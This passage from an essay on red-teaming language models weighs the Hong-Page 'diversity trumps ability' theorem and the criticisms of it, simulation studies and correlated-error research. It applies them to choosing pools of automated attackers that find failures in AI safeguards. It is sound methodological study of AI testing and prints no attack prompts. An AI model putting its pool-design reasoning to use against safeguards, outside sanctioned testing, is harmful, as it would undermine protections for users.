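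Disagreement among judges is also useful when the correct answer isn't known. Krogh and Vedelsby used their networks' disagreement to choose which new examples to label, and in a simple test the ensemble learned better from these than from randomly chosen ones. A tester could likewise have a person review the reports on which the judges disagree. This would miss any false report that every judge accepts, so the person should also check a random sample of the reports on which the judges agree.

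## The Hong-Page theorem and the mathematical objections to it

The "diversity trumps ability" theorem is about groups that search, so it seems to fit a pool of attackers better than theorems about averaging and voting, which describe groups that have to settle on one answer. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 job applicants, all of whom score between 60% and 90%, and can hire either the 20 with the highest scores or 20 at random. They give conditions under which they conclude that the random 20 do better.

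If the Hong-Page theorem applied to red teaming, a random selection of attackers could beat a team of the strongest ones. But the theorem assumes that a second copy of a solver adds nothing to the first, which is rarely true of language models.

### What the theorem assumes

Hong and Page start with a finite set $X$ of possible solutions. A value function $V$, the same for everyone, gives each solution a score between 0 and 1, and exactly one solution, $x^*$, scores 1. A *problem solver* is a map $\phi$ from $X$ to itself, so that a search starting at $x$ stops at $\phi(x)$. Every solver satisfies two conditions:

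$$V(\phi(x))\ge V(x),\qquad \phi(\phi(x))=\phi(x).$$

The first means that a search never ends at a worse solution than it started from. The second means that once a solver stops, it gains nothing by searching again from where it stopped.

A solver's ability is its average score, $\sum_x V(\phi(x))\,\nu(x)$, where $\nu(x)$ is the probability of starting at $x$ and is never zero. Hong and Page then make three assumptions about the population of solvers:

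1. *Difficulty.* No solver reaches $x^*$ from every starting point.
2. *Diversity.* For every solution $x$ other than $x^*$, some solver moves away from it, so that $\phi(x)\ne x$.
3. *Uniqueness.* Exactly one solver has the highest ability.

A team can use any method, as long as the team gets stuck only where every member would get stuck. For example, members can take turns, each starting where the last one stopped.

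The theorem compares two teams of $N_1$ solvers. The first is drawn at random from the population, and each draw can pick any solver, including one already drawn. The second consists of the $N_1$ best solvers from a separate, larger set of $N$ random draws. With probability one, there are values of $N_1$ and $N$ for which the random team has the higher average score.

Romaniega gives a small example that meets all the assumptions, with four solutions worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and every starting point equally likely.

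| Starting point | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.5) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1) | d | d | d |
| Average score | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best but gets stuck at b. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and Solver 1 can then go on to d. Here is how some possible teams do:

| Team | Average score | Starting points from which it reaches d |
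|---|---|---|
| Any number of copies of Solver 1 | 0.75 | 2 of 4 |
| Solvers 1 and 3, taking turns | 0.75 | 2 of 4 |
| Solvers 2 and 3, taking turns | 0.81 | 1 of 4 |
| Solvers 1 and 2, taking turns | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| All three, searching separately and keeping the best result | 0.81 | 2 of 4 |

Solver 3 behaves differently from Solver 1 but adds nothing to it. Solvers 2 and 3 together have a higher average score than Solver 1, although they reach d less often. Romaniega writes that no team without Solver 1 can outperform it in this example. That is true of reaching d but not of the average score, which the theorem uses. Similarly, a pool of red-team agents could produce better near misses than a single attacker and still find fewer failures.

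The last row shows how much the theorem relies on members building on each other's work. No solver reaches d from a or b by itself, so three separate searches reach d no more often than Solver 1 does alone.

### The proof, and where copies enter

The first half of the proof shows that a large random team almost certainly finds the best solution. Let $m$ be the probability of drawing the solver that is least likely to appear. At any solution other than $x^*$, at least one solver can move, so a single random draw is stuck there with probability at most $1-m$. Adding up over all such solutions gives

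$$P(n\text{ draws are all stuck at some }x\ne x^*)\;\le\;(|X|-1)(1-m)^n.$$

This bound shrinks exponentially as the team grows. In the example, if each solver is equally likely to be drawn, the bound is below 0.1% after 20 draws. The Borel-Cantelli lemma then implies that the random team's average score approaches 1 with probability one.

The second half concerns the team of the $N_1$ best solvers among $N$ draws. Let $\phi^*$ be the best solver and $\mu(\phi^*)$ the chance of drawing it. By the law of large numbers, its share of the draws approaches $\mu(\phi^*)$ as $N$ grows. When $N$ is large enough, and at least $2N_1/\mu(\phi^*)$, the draws include more than $N_1$ copies of $\phi^*$, so every member of the team is a copy of $\phi^*$. Because $\phi^*$ gains nothing from searching again where it stopped, the team scores exactly what one copy scores, which is less than 1 by the difficulty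 assumption and less than the score of a large enough random team.

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, illustrates this with a die whose six faces each represent a different solver. Fifty throws have a probability above 99.9% of including all six. Ten thousand throws will include the best solver about 1,667 times, so the best fifty solvers drawn are all copies of it. These fifty copies are the "high-ability" team in the proof.

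Hong and Page acknowledge that the best team consists of identical solvers, but call this an artefact of the finite version. They say that in a more general version the best solvers are similar but not identical. Romaniega replies that this result depends on an extra assumption that the best solvers cluster around the very best one. Either way, the theorem assumes that the best solvers are similar rather than proving it.

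*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that when a searcher moves step by step towards better solutions, the best individual strategies tend to be alike, except in the most irregular problems. This claim is about a class of problems, so a tester would have to check whether it applies to attackers.

### An error in the diversity assumption

Hong and Page describe the diversity assumption as meaning that when one solver gets stuck, another can always find an improvement. Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, points out that the formal assumption only requires another solver to move to a different solution, which need not be better. Thompson gives a counterexample in which four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. The best solver goes from a to d but stays put at b and c. A second solver moves from b to c, and a third moves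 from c to b. Some solver can move from every solution except d, so the assumption holds, but a team that starts at b or c can never reach d. No team does better than the best solver alone, so the theorem is false as stated.

Thompson's repair is to require that no two solutions have the same value. Every move is then an improvement.

Page replied in a 2015 letter to the same journal, which Romaniega quotes. He called the counterexample erroneous because it violates a condition in his book *The Difference*, that some solvers can always find a solution of higher value. Romaniega objects that the book's condition is weaker and requires only that no solution except the best is a local optimum for every solver. They disagree about what "local optimum" means, and the 2004 paper supports both readings. Its verbal definition is a solution from which the solver finds nothing of higher value. By that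 definition, b and c are local optima for every solver in Thompson's example, and Page is right. But the formal theorem uses $\phi(x)\ne x$, and the counterexample refutes that version.

Daniel Kuehn, in a 2017 reply to Thompson that Romaniega also quotes, calls the problem a "mathematical hiccup" that a simple tie-breaking rule can fix. Romaniega answers, correctly, that such a rule chooses between b and c and never leads to d. But the rule could still repair the theorem. If it ranks c above b, the third solver's move from c to b is a move to a worse option, which a solver by definition cannot make, so the counterexample no longer meets the theorem's assumptions. This amounts to the repair Thompson suggested, so the error is real but easy to fix.

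### The charge that the theorem is trivial

Thompson's more serious objection is to the corrected theorem. It assumes that every solver sometimes fails alone, that all the solvers together always succeed, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. It follows immediately that all the solvers together beat any number of copies of the best one. Thompson concludes that the theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions.

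Romaniega makes the same point with a version that uses neither probability nor copies of solvers. All the solvers take turns, starting from any solution. Until the team reaches $x^*$, at least one solver can move to a better solution. Since there are only finitely many solutions, the team must eventually reach $x^*$, while the best solver alone, by assumption, sometimes doesn't. An even shorter argument uses just two solvers. If the best one gets stuck at a solution that another can improve, the pair outperforms the best one alone.

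The objection matters because the theorem's conclusion follows so directly from its assumptions. Anyone who doubts that a particular varied team would beat its best member has the same reason to doubt that the team meets the assumptions, so the proof can't help settle the question. Being easy to prove isn't a fault in itself, since every valid theorem follows from its assumptions.

Romaniega also asks what the random draws contribute. Hong and Page don't fix the size of the random team in advance, so it can grow until it contains every solver it needs. In an example with 12 solvers, Romaniega calculates that this takes about 17 draws on average if the team needs only the best solver and one that complements it, and about 36 if it needs everyone. The theorem gives no guarantee for a smaller team. In the three-solver example, a random pair reaches d from two of the four starting points on average,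 no more than Solver 1 does alone, although the pair's average score is higher.

The assumptions also imply more than Hong and Page claim. A large enough random team would always find the best solution, and its members would always agree on it. Romaniega argues that anyone who finds this unrealistic should reject at least one of the assumptions.

### Hiring, democracy and the missing comparison

Page claims in his book that the theorem is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true", and recommends seeking out difference when hiring two hundred employees from a pool of thousands. Thompson replies that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring. The proof generally needs teams much larger than the number of distinct solvers, which an employer could form only by cloning applicants. People can also divide up work, which the solvers in the theorem can't do. In Thompson's example, ten people painting a house probably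 wouldn't all paint the same wall, as ten copies of one algorithm would.

Hong and Page say they compare the top 20 applicants with a random 20. Romaniega shows that the theorem really compares the single best applicant with a group that includes everyone needed to beat that person, and usually that person too. If the top team can't include the same applicant twice, it may include all the applicants who make the random team successful, and the theorem no longer holds. The theorem may also fail if a tester chooses both teams from one group of fixed size.

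The assumption of a unique best solver is less secure than Hong and Page suggest. They write that it holds whenever no two solutions have the same value and all starting points are equally likely. Romaniega disproves this with an example that works when four solutions have the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. One solver stays at the first two solutions and moves from the third to the fourth. Another moves from the first two to the third and stays if it starts at the third. Both have an average score of 0.625, and together they always reach the best solution, so no random team can beat a top team that includes both. Such exact ties are rare, and Hong and Page's word "generically" allows for them. But in practice ability can only be estimated, so several solvers may share first place.

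The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used the theorem to argue that democracies make better decisions when they include more people. Romaniega rejects this argument, partly because it omits several of the theorem's assumptions. In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, Barrett (2025) argues that critics are wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. Landemore and Sakai review results of this kind in *Revisiting Plato's Cave* and find that they generally support inclusive deliberation, but also support bringing experts back in some contexts.

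### A theorem with the opposite conclusion

Romaniega changes a few of the theorem's assumptions to show how much depends on them, and proves that "ability trumps diversity". In this version, any member may act next, and the search ends if one member changes a solution and another immediately reverses the change, which Romaniega treats as an unresolved disagreement.

No member of the ability team ever makes a solution worse. They all know the answer from certain starting points, and at any other point exactly one of them has something new to suggest. The diversity team has a much wider range of suggestions, but one member makes one particular solution worse, so the team can go back and forth between two solutions and stop there. The ability team outperforms the diversity team because it always reaches the best solution.

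This theorem is open to the same objection as the original, because its assumptions make one team perfect and the other imperfect. The ability team is also quite varied, since some member can improve on any solution except the best one. Romaniega claims only that equally plausible assumptions can reverse the conclusion, not that the result describes real groups.

Its premise could matter for attackers that edit a shared draft, since one might spoil another's promising work. A system can avoid this by always keeping the best draft so far. The problem doesn't arise when attackers work separately.

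### Restating the theorem for attackers

The theorem is about finding one best solution, but a red-team pool tries to find many failures. One way to connect the two is to treat a "solution" as the list of failures found so far. Its value is coverage, the share of existing failures on the list, and the best solution is the complete list. An attacker starts with a list and adds the failures it finds.

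Suppose attacker $i$ finds the same set of failures, $S_i$, every time it runs. It then turns a list $L$ into $L\cup S_i$. If $F$ is the set of all failures, and all starting lists are equally likely, Hong and Page's assumptions become:

| Assumption | Meaning for attackers |
|---|---|
| No solver always reaches the optimum | No attacker finds every failure: $S_i\ne F$ |
| Some solver can move from every other point | The attackers together find every failure: $S_1\cup\dots\cup S_k=F$ |
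| One solver is uniquely best | One attacker finds more failures than any other |
| A solver gains nothing by searching again | A second run of an attacker finds nothing new |

Two lists of findings with the same length have the same value, but these ties are harmless here because a list only grows. The attackers don't need to see each other's work, because merging their separate findings gives the same list as taking turns.

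The conclusion is that $|S_1\cup\dots\cup S_k|>|S^*|$, where $S^*$ is the set that the best attacker finds. This resembles the condition for a pool to win at equal budgets, but here it follows directly from the first two rows of the table. Its usefulness to a tester depends on whether real attackers meet the assumptions.

#### Whether some attacker can reach every failure

A tester can't confirm the second assumption, because nobody knows the full set of failures in a real system. Even when researchers have a list of known flaws, pools miss some of them. In HoF-Bench, twelve runs of three inexpensive models missed 25 of the 95. Later runs might find some of these, but all three models may be unable to find the others.

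Testers who accepted the assumption would also have to accept that a large enough random pool would find every failure, and that they could then declare the target free of undiscovered ones. A red team cannot use the theorem to justify that declaration, because the theorem assumes full coverage.

A pool can beat its best member without full coverage. As in the two-solver argument, it only needs one attacker that finds something the best one misses. This condition is easier to meet and to test than full coverage, but it doesn't always hold. For example, the three weaker Gemini models never broke Gemini 4 Argon.

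#### Whether attackers share a measure of progress

When attackers work separately, a shared value function means that the tester judges all their findings by one standard and merges duplicates at one level, such as technique or harm. Whether the diversity assumption holds can depend on that level. An attacker that causes familiar harms by a new technique improves the list of findings if the tester counts techniques, but not if the tester counts harms.

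When attackers share drafts, the value function must also rank unfinished attacks, so that each attacker can tell which draft to build on. The DeepMind swarm has a shared leaderboard for this purpose. But a high-ranking draft isn't necessarily closer to success, and one that looks promising to its author may be a dead end for another attacker. The theorem rules this out by assuming that every solver values solutions the same way and never makes one worse.

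Some judges report only whether an attack worked. All unsuccessful drafts then have the same value, and ties like the one in Thompson's counterexample become normal. One attacker could reword a draft and another could reword it back, so someone can always move but the pool gets no closer to a working attack. The assumption would rule this out only if it required that, for every unsuccessful draft, some attacker can turn it into a working attack in a single search.

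If there is only one failure to find and the only states are "found" and "not found", the diversity and difficulty assumptions contradict each other. The diversity assumption requires an attacker that gets from "not found" to "found". That attacker would always succeed, but under the difficulty assumption no attacker always succeeds.

Judges also make mistakes. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* criticises political uses of the theorem for relying on an "oracle assumption" and so underestimating how complex real problems are. In red teaming, an oracle would be a judge that never accepts a false report or rejects a real failure. An ordinary judge can accept false reports, so the list of reported failures can grow without covering any more real ones.

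#### Whether repeated runs are copies

The theorem compares two teams of the same size, but the comparison is uneven because it assumes that an extra copy of a team member adds nothing. Only one member of the best team therefore does any useful work. Thompson calls this assumption "strikingly restrictive and artificial". Romaniega suggests two more realistic alternatives, in which a second copy either improves on the first one's answer or divides the work with it. Under either alternative, the theorem's conclusion no longer follows in general.

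Language models usually behave more like these alternatives. The repeated runs in HoF-Bench showed that a second run of the same model has a real chance of finding something new.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with ten failures, attacker A always finds the six easy failures and never finds the four hard ones, while attacker B does the opposite. Fifty runs of A find six failures, and any team that includes both attackers finds all ten. With A's original chances, 0.9 for each easy failure and 0.1 for each hard one, fifty runs of A find 9.98 failures on average, so the best possible mixture could add only 0.02. But with only two runs, replacing one run of A with the original B made a noticeable difference. The theorem is about teams as large as necessary, so it can't describe the smaller budgets at which variety helps in this example.

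Treating each random seed as a separate solver could rescue the assumption that copies of a solver add nothing, but the theorem would then give no reason to use a second model. A language model with a fixed seed and fixed settings should, in principle, do the same thing every time, so copies of it would be redundant. The "best solver" would be the model's luckiest run, the "best team" would replay that run, and fresh runs of the same model would count as a diverse team. The theorem would then favour running the strongest attacker repeatedly with new seeds over replaying its best run, which is already obvious to testers.

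The assumption is nearly correct in some situations. Replaying a fixed set of attack texts adds little, at least if the target responds consistently. A trained attacker that has settled on one trick may nearly repeat itself. Another run of the attacker Shade would probably achieve very little on the 17 coding scenarios it had failed to break in 200 attempts each. A different attacker may be the only practical way to find failures like these, if it can find them at all.

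#### Choosing the rival team

A top team of real attackers needn't consist of copies of one attacker, partly because measured success rates are uncertain. If an attacker breaks 34 of 100 scenarios, its success rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a rival that breaks 30 could easily be just as good. The best attacker can also change with the number of runs, as it did in the earlier example.

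A tester can therefore get some variety by choosing several strong attackers from different developers. The theorem doesn't compare such a team with a random one, so it gives no reason to prefer random attackers. Random selection would also sometimes bring in attackers like Solver 3, which differs from the best attacker but is never useful alongside it.

The part of the Hong-Page theorem that still holds after these objections is a special case of the earlier condition for running attacker B instead of repeating attacker A, $E[q_A(q_B-q_A)]<0$. If every miss probability is either 0 or 1, the condition holds exactly when B finds at least one failure that A misses. Such an attacker is a better second choice than a copy of the best one, however weak it is overall. When repeated runs can find new failures, B has to find more of what A missed than A would find by trying again, and the theorem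 can't be used to predict whether it will.

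## Simulations and later models of ability against diversity

Hong and Page wrote their theorem to explain a computer experiment. The experiment supports variety better than the theorem does, because its team of the best solvers has ten different members rather than ten copies of one.

### The ring experiment

Hong and Page put 2,000 points on a ring and give each an independent random value between 0 and 100. A solver is an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 solvers. From its starting point, a solver looks ahead by its first step size and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries its second step size from wherever it is, then its third, then the first again, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value.

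On a smaller ring with 200 points, the solver (1, 4, 11) at point 194 first checks point 195. If that point is worse, the solver stays at 194 and checks point 198. If 198 is better, it moves there and checks the point 11 steps ahead, which is point 9 because the ring wraps around.

As in the theorem, a solver's ability is its average score, here over 2,000 equally likely starting points. A team works as a relay, with each member starting where the last one got stuck, until nobody can improve on the current point. Its score is an average over the same starting points. To rerun the experiment, one scores all 1,320 solvers on a ring, forms one team from the ten best and another from ten random ones, runs both relays on that same ring, and repeats with new values. Hong and Page averaged 50 trials:

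| Team size and largest step | Score of the best solvers | Score of random solvers | Diversity (best, random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71%, 91% |
| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75%, 91% |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74%, 94% |

Diversity here is the share of places in their lists where two solvers have different step sizes, averaged over all pairs in the team.

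The random team wins because it gets stuck less often. A solver with three step sizes is stuck at any point that beats three particular others, which is true of one point in four. A team working in relay is stuck only where all its step sizes fail. If the team has all 12 sizes, that happens at one point in 13. Ten random solvers have about 11.3 of the 12 sizes between them on average, whereas the best solvers tend to share the same few. The gap narrows with 20 solvers because the random team has almost no step sizes left to add, while the best team still has some.

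The solvers also differ very little in ability. In one typical run, the best of the 1,320 scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing members at random barely lowered the team's average ability. Attackers can differ far more, as they did in the DeepMind comparison.

The experiment also doesn't penalize solvers for checking more points. Thompson points out that a solver that checked all 2,000 would always find the highest, so no team could beat it. Thompson also argues that the theorem doesn't explain the experiment, because its assumptions usually fail on the ring. Every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest is within reach ahead of it, and with steps of up to 20, the chance of that is about 1%.

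### Why the best solvers are mostly lucky

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment with teams of nine on 1,000 random rings. Teams of the best solvers averaged 92.53 and random teams averaged 94.82, with the random team winning on 97.6% of the rings. The result therefore holds reliably in this set-up, but the researchers question what "best" means in it.

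Because neighbouring values are unrelated, no step size is better than another in general. A solver scores well on a ring when its three steps happen to suit that ring's arrangement of values. On one ring, the nine best solvers all used steps of 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the 12 step sizes. On the next two rings, none of the top nine used either step. Over 100 rings, the best solvers used each step size about equally often. Grim and colleagues conclude that these solvers are closer to the "luckiest" than to experts, since an expert should also do well on new questions of the same kind.

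The best team would therefore do even worse on a fresh ring, because its members would lose their small advantage in ability, which came from the old values, but would still share most of their step sizes.

### Randomness or coverage

Thompson reproduced the random team's win but disputed that diversity caused it. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm, as they do in tests for prime numbers. If diversity were the cause, a team with the highest possible diversity score should beat a random one. Thompson built several such teams of ten, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random teams. The diversity score measures how much two lists disagree, so it could also be called "hostility", and the same reasoning would then lead employers to hire people who dislike each other. Thompson suggests that "randomness trumps diversity" would be as good a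 slogan for the result.

Daniel Singer, a member of Grim's team, replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). According to Grim and colleagues, Singer argues that recent research on complexity doesn't support crediting randomness, and shows that diverse teams are clearly stronger than random ones when diversity is measured in certain ways.

The choice of measure matters because Hong and Page compare the lists place by place. Their score treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both solvers try the same three steps. Ten solvers could therefore get a perfect diversity score while using only ten of the 20 available step sizes, which may be what hurt Thompson's teams. In Thompson's printed example, the ten best solvers and the ten random ones have similar total diversity scores, 120 and 131 out of a possible 135, but the best solvers use ten of the 20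 step sizes and the random ones use 19.

The online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* tests coverage of step sizes directly. It builds a team by choosing the first member at random and then choosing later members to repeat as few step sizes as possible. With steps of up to 12, four members are enough to cover every step size. This team beat the random one in every condition that the supplement charts, but the charts rescale the scores, so they don't show the size of the gap. Randomness can't explain the difference, because both teams involve chance and they differ in the rule against repetition.

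Thompson was right that the original diversity score doesn't explain the result, but coverage does. Someone assembling a pool of attackers would apply this by picking each new attacker for techniques the others lack. Picking attackers at random is a cruder way to get that coverage.

### When skill carries over

Grim and colleagues modeled problems on which expertise is possible by making the ring smoother. They gave random values to only some of the points and joined these with straight lines, so that values rise and fall gradually. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the points with random values.

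Smoothing makes some step sizes better than others on almost every ring. A solver can use a step of 1 to climb any slope to its top and a step of 12 to jump across a dip. At a smoothing factor of 4, nearly all of the top nine solvers used a step of 1, and 96% used a step of 12. A solver's score on one ring also helped predict its score on another of the same smoothness, which it didn't when the values were purely random.

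In relays of nine solvers with steps of up to 12, the random team stayed ahead of the best team until the smoothing factor reached about 4, then fell behind. In the supplement's runs, it fell behind between 5 and 6. The best team's lead was small. At a factor of 6, it scored 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the random team scored 0.756.

The best team can lose even when its members' skill carries over. At a smoothing factor of 1, practically every top solver's list already included a step of 1, but random teams were still ahead. The range of possible steps also matters. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best team won with steps of up to 12 but lost with steps of up to 24. Grim and colleagues' rough rule is that random teams win when the largest possible step is at least three times the smoothing factor. They think this is partly because a few good step sizes make up a smaller share of a wider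 range, so a team of similar experts leaves more of the range untried.

### Relay, tournament and team size

In a *tournament*, all the members search from the same point at once, and the best point anyone finds becomes everyone's next starting point. Hong and Page say their findings didn't seem to depend on whether solvers took turns or searched together, but Grim and colleagues found that it matters a great deal on smoother rings. Tournaments favour random teams, which won many of the cases that the best team had won as a relay. Presumably this is because similar solvers that start from the same point mostly end at the same point, so their work in that round is redundant.

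Small teams do better when made up of the best solvers, and larger teams do better when made up of random solvers, up to nine solvers, the largest size tested in the supplement. This again fits the coverage explanation, because three random solvers have at most nine distinct step sizes between them, and usually fewer.

Teams that mixed the best solvers with random ones often beat teams of only one kind. In tournaments, every mixed team did better than nine of the best or nine random solvers, and the strongest mixed teams had three or four of the best. In relays on rings with a smoothing factor above 8, the strongest teams had about seven or eight of the best solvers and one or two random ones. A single top solver usually did far worse than any team, but it beat the team of nine random solvers in relays with steps of up to 24 and a smoothing factor between 20 and 30.

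The DeepMind swarm, whose agents all build on the leading entries of a shared leaderboard, is closer to a tournament than to a relay. Attackers that work separately until the tester merges their findings fit neither description, because none of them starts from another's result. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) used simulations and human participants to compare chains, in which each solver improved on the previous one's solution, with groups whose members worked alone and kept the best answer. Which method did better depended on the combination of the solvers' skill and the problem's complexity.

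Even Barrett, a defender of the theorem, accepts that diversity "doesn't really trump ability" and takes from it the narrower idea of baton-passing, in which one person continues from where another got stuck. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) are more critical in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. After replicating Hong and Page's models, they judge them inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability because the models don't reliably show when diversity wins. The results of Grim and colleagues are consistent with this criticism, since whether diversity or ability wins changes with almost every setting.

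### A model with separate controls for ability and diversity

On the ring, the most able solvers are also the most similar, so making a team more able also makes it less varied. *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, January 2023) proposes a simpler model that separates ability from variety.

There are $n$ possible skills, and a problem is a set $P$ of $p$ skills, any one of which would solve it. Problems with a larger $p$ are easier. A solver has a weakness $R(i)$ for each skill $i$, which is the chance that the skill fails when it is one of those that could help. If skills fail independently, the solver's chance of failure, averaged over all problems of equal difficulty, is

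$$F_R(p)=\binom np^{-1}\sum_{|P|=p}\;\prod_{i\in P}R(i).$$

For a team of two, the weakness for each skill is the product $R_1(i)R_2(i)$, just as the chance that two independent attackers both miss a failure is $q_Aq_B$.

Suppose there are 20 skills and each member has two of them. The table gives the team's chance of success, calculated from the formula, for three of the teams that Geller and Misiurewicz discuss. A strength of 0.5 means the skill works half the time.

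| Skills that would solve the problem | Same two skills, strength 0.5 | Same two skills, strength 0.7 | Four different skills, strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 (hardest) | 7.5% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 of 20 | 34.5% | 41.1% | 42.5% |
| 10 of 20 | 61.7% | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| 15 of 20 | 81.4% | 90.7% | 85.3% |
| 20 of 20 (easiest) | 93.8% | 99.2% | 93.8% |

When the members' strength stays at 0.5, having different skills helps at every difficulty level except the easiest. Geller and Misiurewicz prove that this holds generally in their model. The more varied team beats the abler one on harder problems, where seven or fewer skills are useful, because the main danger there is that nobody has a useful skill. The abler team does better when eight or more skills are useful, because somebody nearly always has one and success depends on whether it works. The more varied team's advantage is under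 one percentage point on the hardest problems, while the abler team's is more than five points on the easiest.

They present this as one example and say they don't know how far it applies to real situations. They also prove that for a typical solver and any chosen set of difficulty levels, there can be another solver who is better at exactly those levels and worse at all the others, which makes ability hard to rank. The best attacker on easy targets may therefore not be the best on hard ones.

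#### Defending an organisation

Geller and Misiurewicz also reverse the model to describe defence. An adversary has $p$ of the $n$ possible lines of attack, and the defenders must stop all $p$. Each strength is now the chance of stopping one line, so the chance of stopping the whole attack is the average product of the strengths.

Variety helps defenders even more than it helps problem solvers, because a strong defence against one line of attack can't make up for a gap in another. Two defenders might each guard ten of 20 lines and stop 70% of attacks on the lines they guard. If they guard the same ten, they stop 91% of attacks there and none on the other ten. If they divide the lines between them, they stop 70% everywhere. When an adversary attacks along one random line, the divided defence succeeds 70% of the time and the overlapping one 45.5%. When the adversary uses two lines and the defence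 must stop both attacks, the figures are 49% and about 20%.

Strength can still outweigh coverage against weak attacks. A defence with 97% protection on four lines of attack, 90% on twelve and none on the last four stops a single random attack 73.4% of the time, compared with 70% for the even defence. The uneven defence does worse against an adversary with many lines of attack.

In red teaming, the target's safeguards are the defenders. A pool whose attackers use different techniques tries more lines of attack than one attacker that keeps repeating the same technique, so it is more likely to find one that the safeguards don't cover.

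### What the models predict for attackers

If the attacker that did best on earlier targets also does best on the next, these models imply that it should get most of the budget. Some attack skill seems to carry over, as when RL-Hammer reused tricks from an easy target against a harder one. If the ranking changes from target to target, a high score is partly luck, and a team of top scorers may be near-duplicates with no lasting advantage. A varied team is then the better choice, as long as the other attackers are nearly as good as the top scorers.

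That last condition comes from the ring's narrow range of abilities. The prediction also weakens if there are many techniques to try or if attackers share their progress in a tournament, because random teams could win under those rules even on rings where skill carried over. All of these models measure progress on one problem at a time, so they don't count distinct failures or limit both teams to the same number of queries.

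The mixed teams are probably the most useful guide for a tester who can't tell how well skill carries over. On smoother rings, replacing one random solver with one of the best produced a team that beat even the one built for maximum coverage. It would therefore be a mistake to choose a pool only for variety if that left out the strongest attacker.

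## Errors that language models share

The easiest way to build a varied pool is to pick models from several developers. This works only if those models tend to miss different failures, and they may not, since developers train on much of the same public text. Researchers have rarely measured whether attackers miss the same failures, but they have often measured whether language models get the same test questions wrong. Those studies give reason to doubt that picking models from different developers is enough.

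### Programs written separately

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, and each student got a different set so that shared tests would not remove the same faults from every program.

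Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

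About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee had in explaining joint failures.

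These shared faults would have harmed a system that takes a vote much more than one that pools results. No input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so at least 19 handled each input correctly. A pool of attackers needs only one member to succeed, and a system with that requirement would have missed nothing here. Failures can therefore coincide ten times as often as chance predicts even when no input makes every program fail.

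In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

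Using a different agent system helped only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same system, 34 of 52 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the published counts imply that nearly all the remaining failures came from one set of 419 inputs on which many programs failed.

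Shape of Code raises the possibility that programmers share mistakes partly because they work from the same specification. Attackers that receive the same instructions and tools might miss the same failures for a similar reason, even if their models come from different companies.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used a regression to estimate how this rate changes with the models' characteristics. The last row of the table is the sum of their estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

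| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Rate if models picked wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Change if the models share a developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both models are more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Models from different developers still agree far more often than if they chose at random. On HELM, high accuracy raises agreement about six times as much as a shared developer does. This complicates building a varied pool, because the most capable models are the natural candidates.

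Random choice is a weak standard, though, since a well-written wrong option is meant to be tempting. And a pool of two attackers fails only when both do, whether or not they fail in the same way.

In another experiment, closer to a pool, Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each use a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. With 20 companies, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if each company had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of this agreement is error. Still, the result shows how slowly the share of applicants rejected by every company can shrink as models are added.

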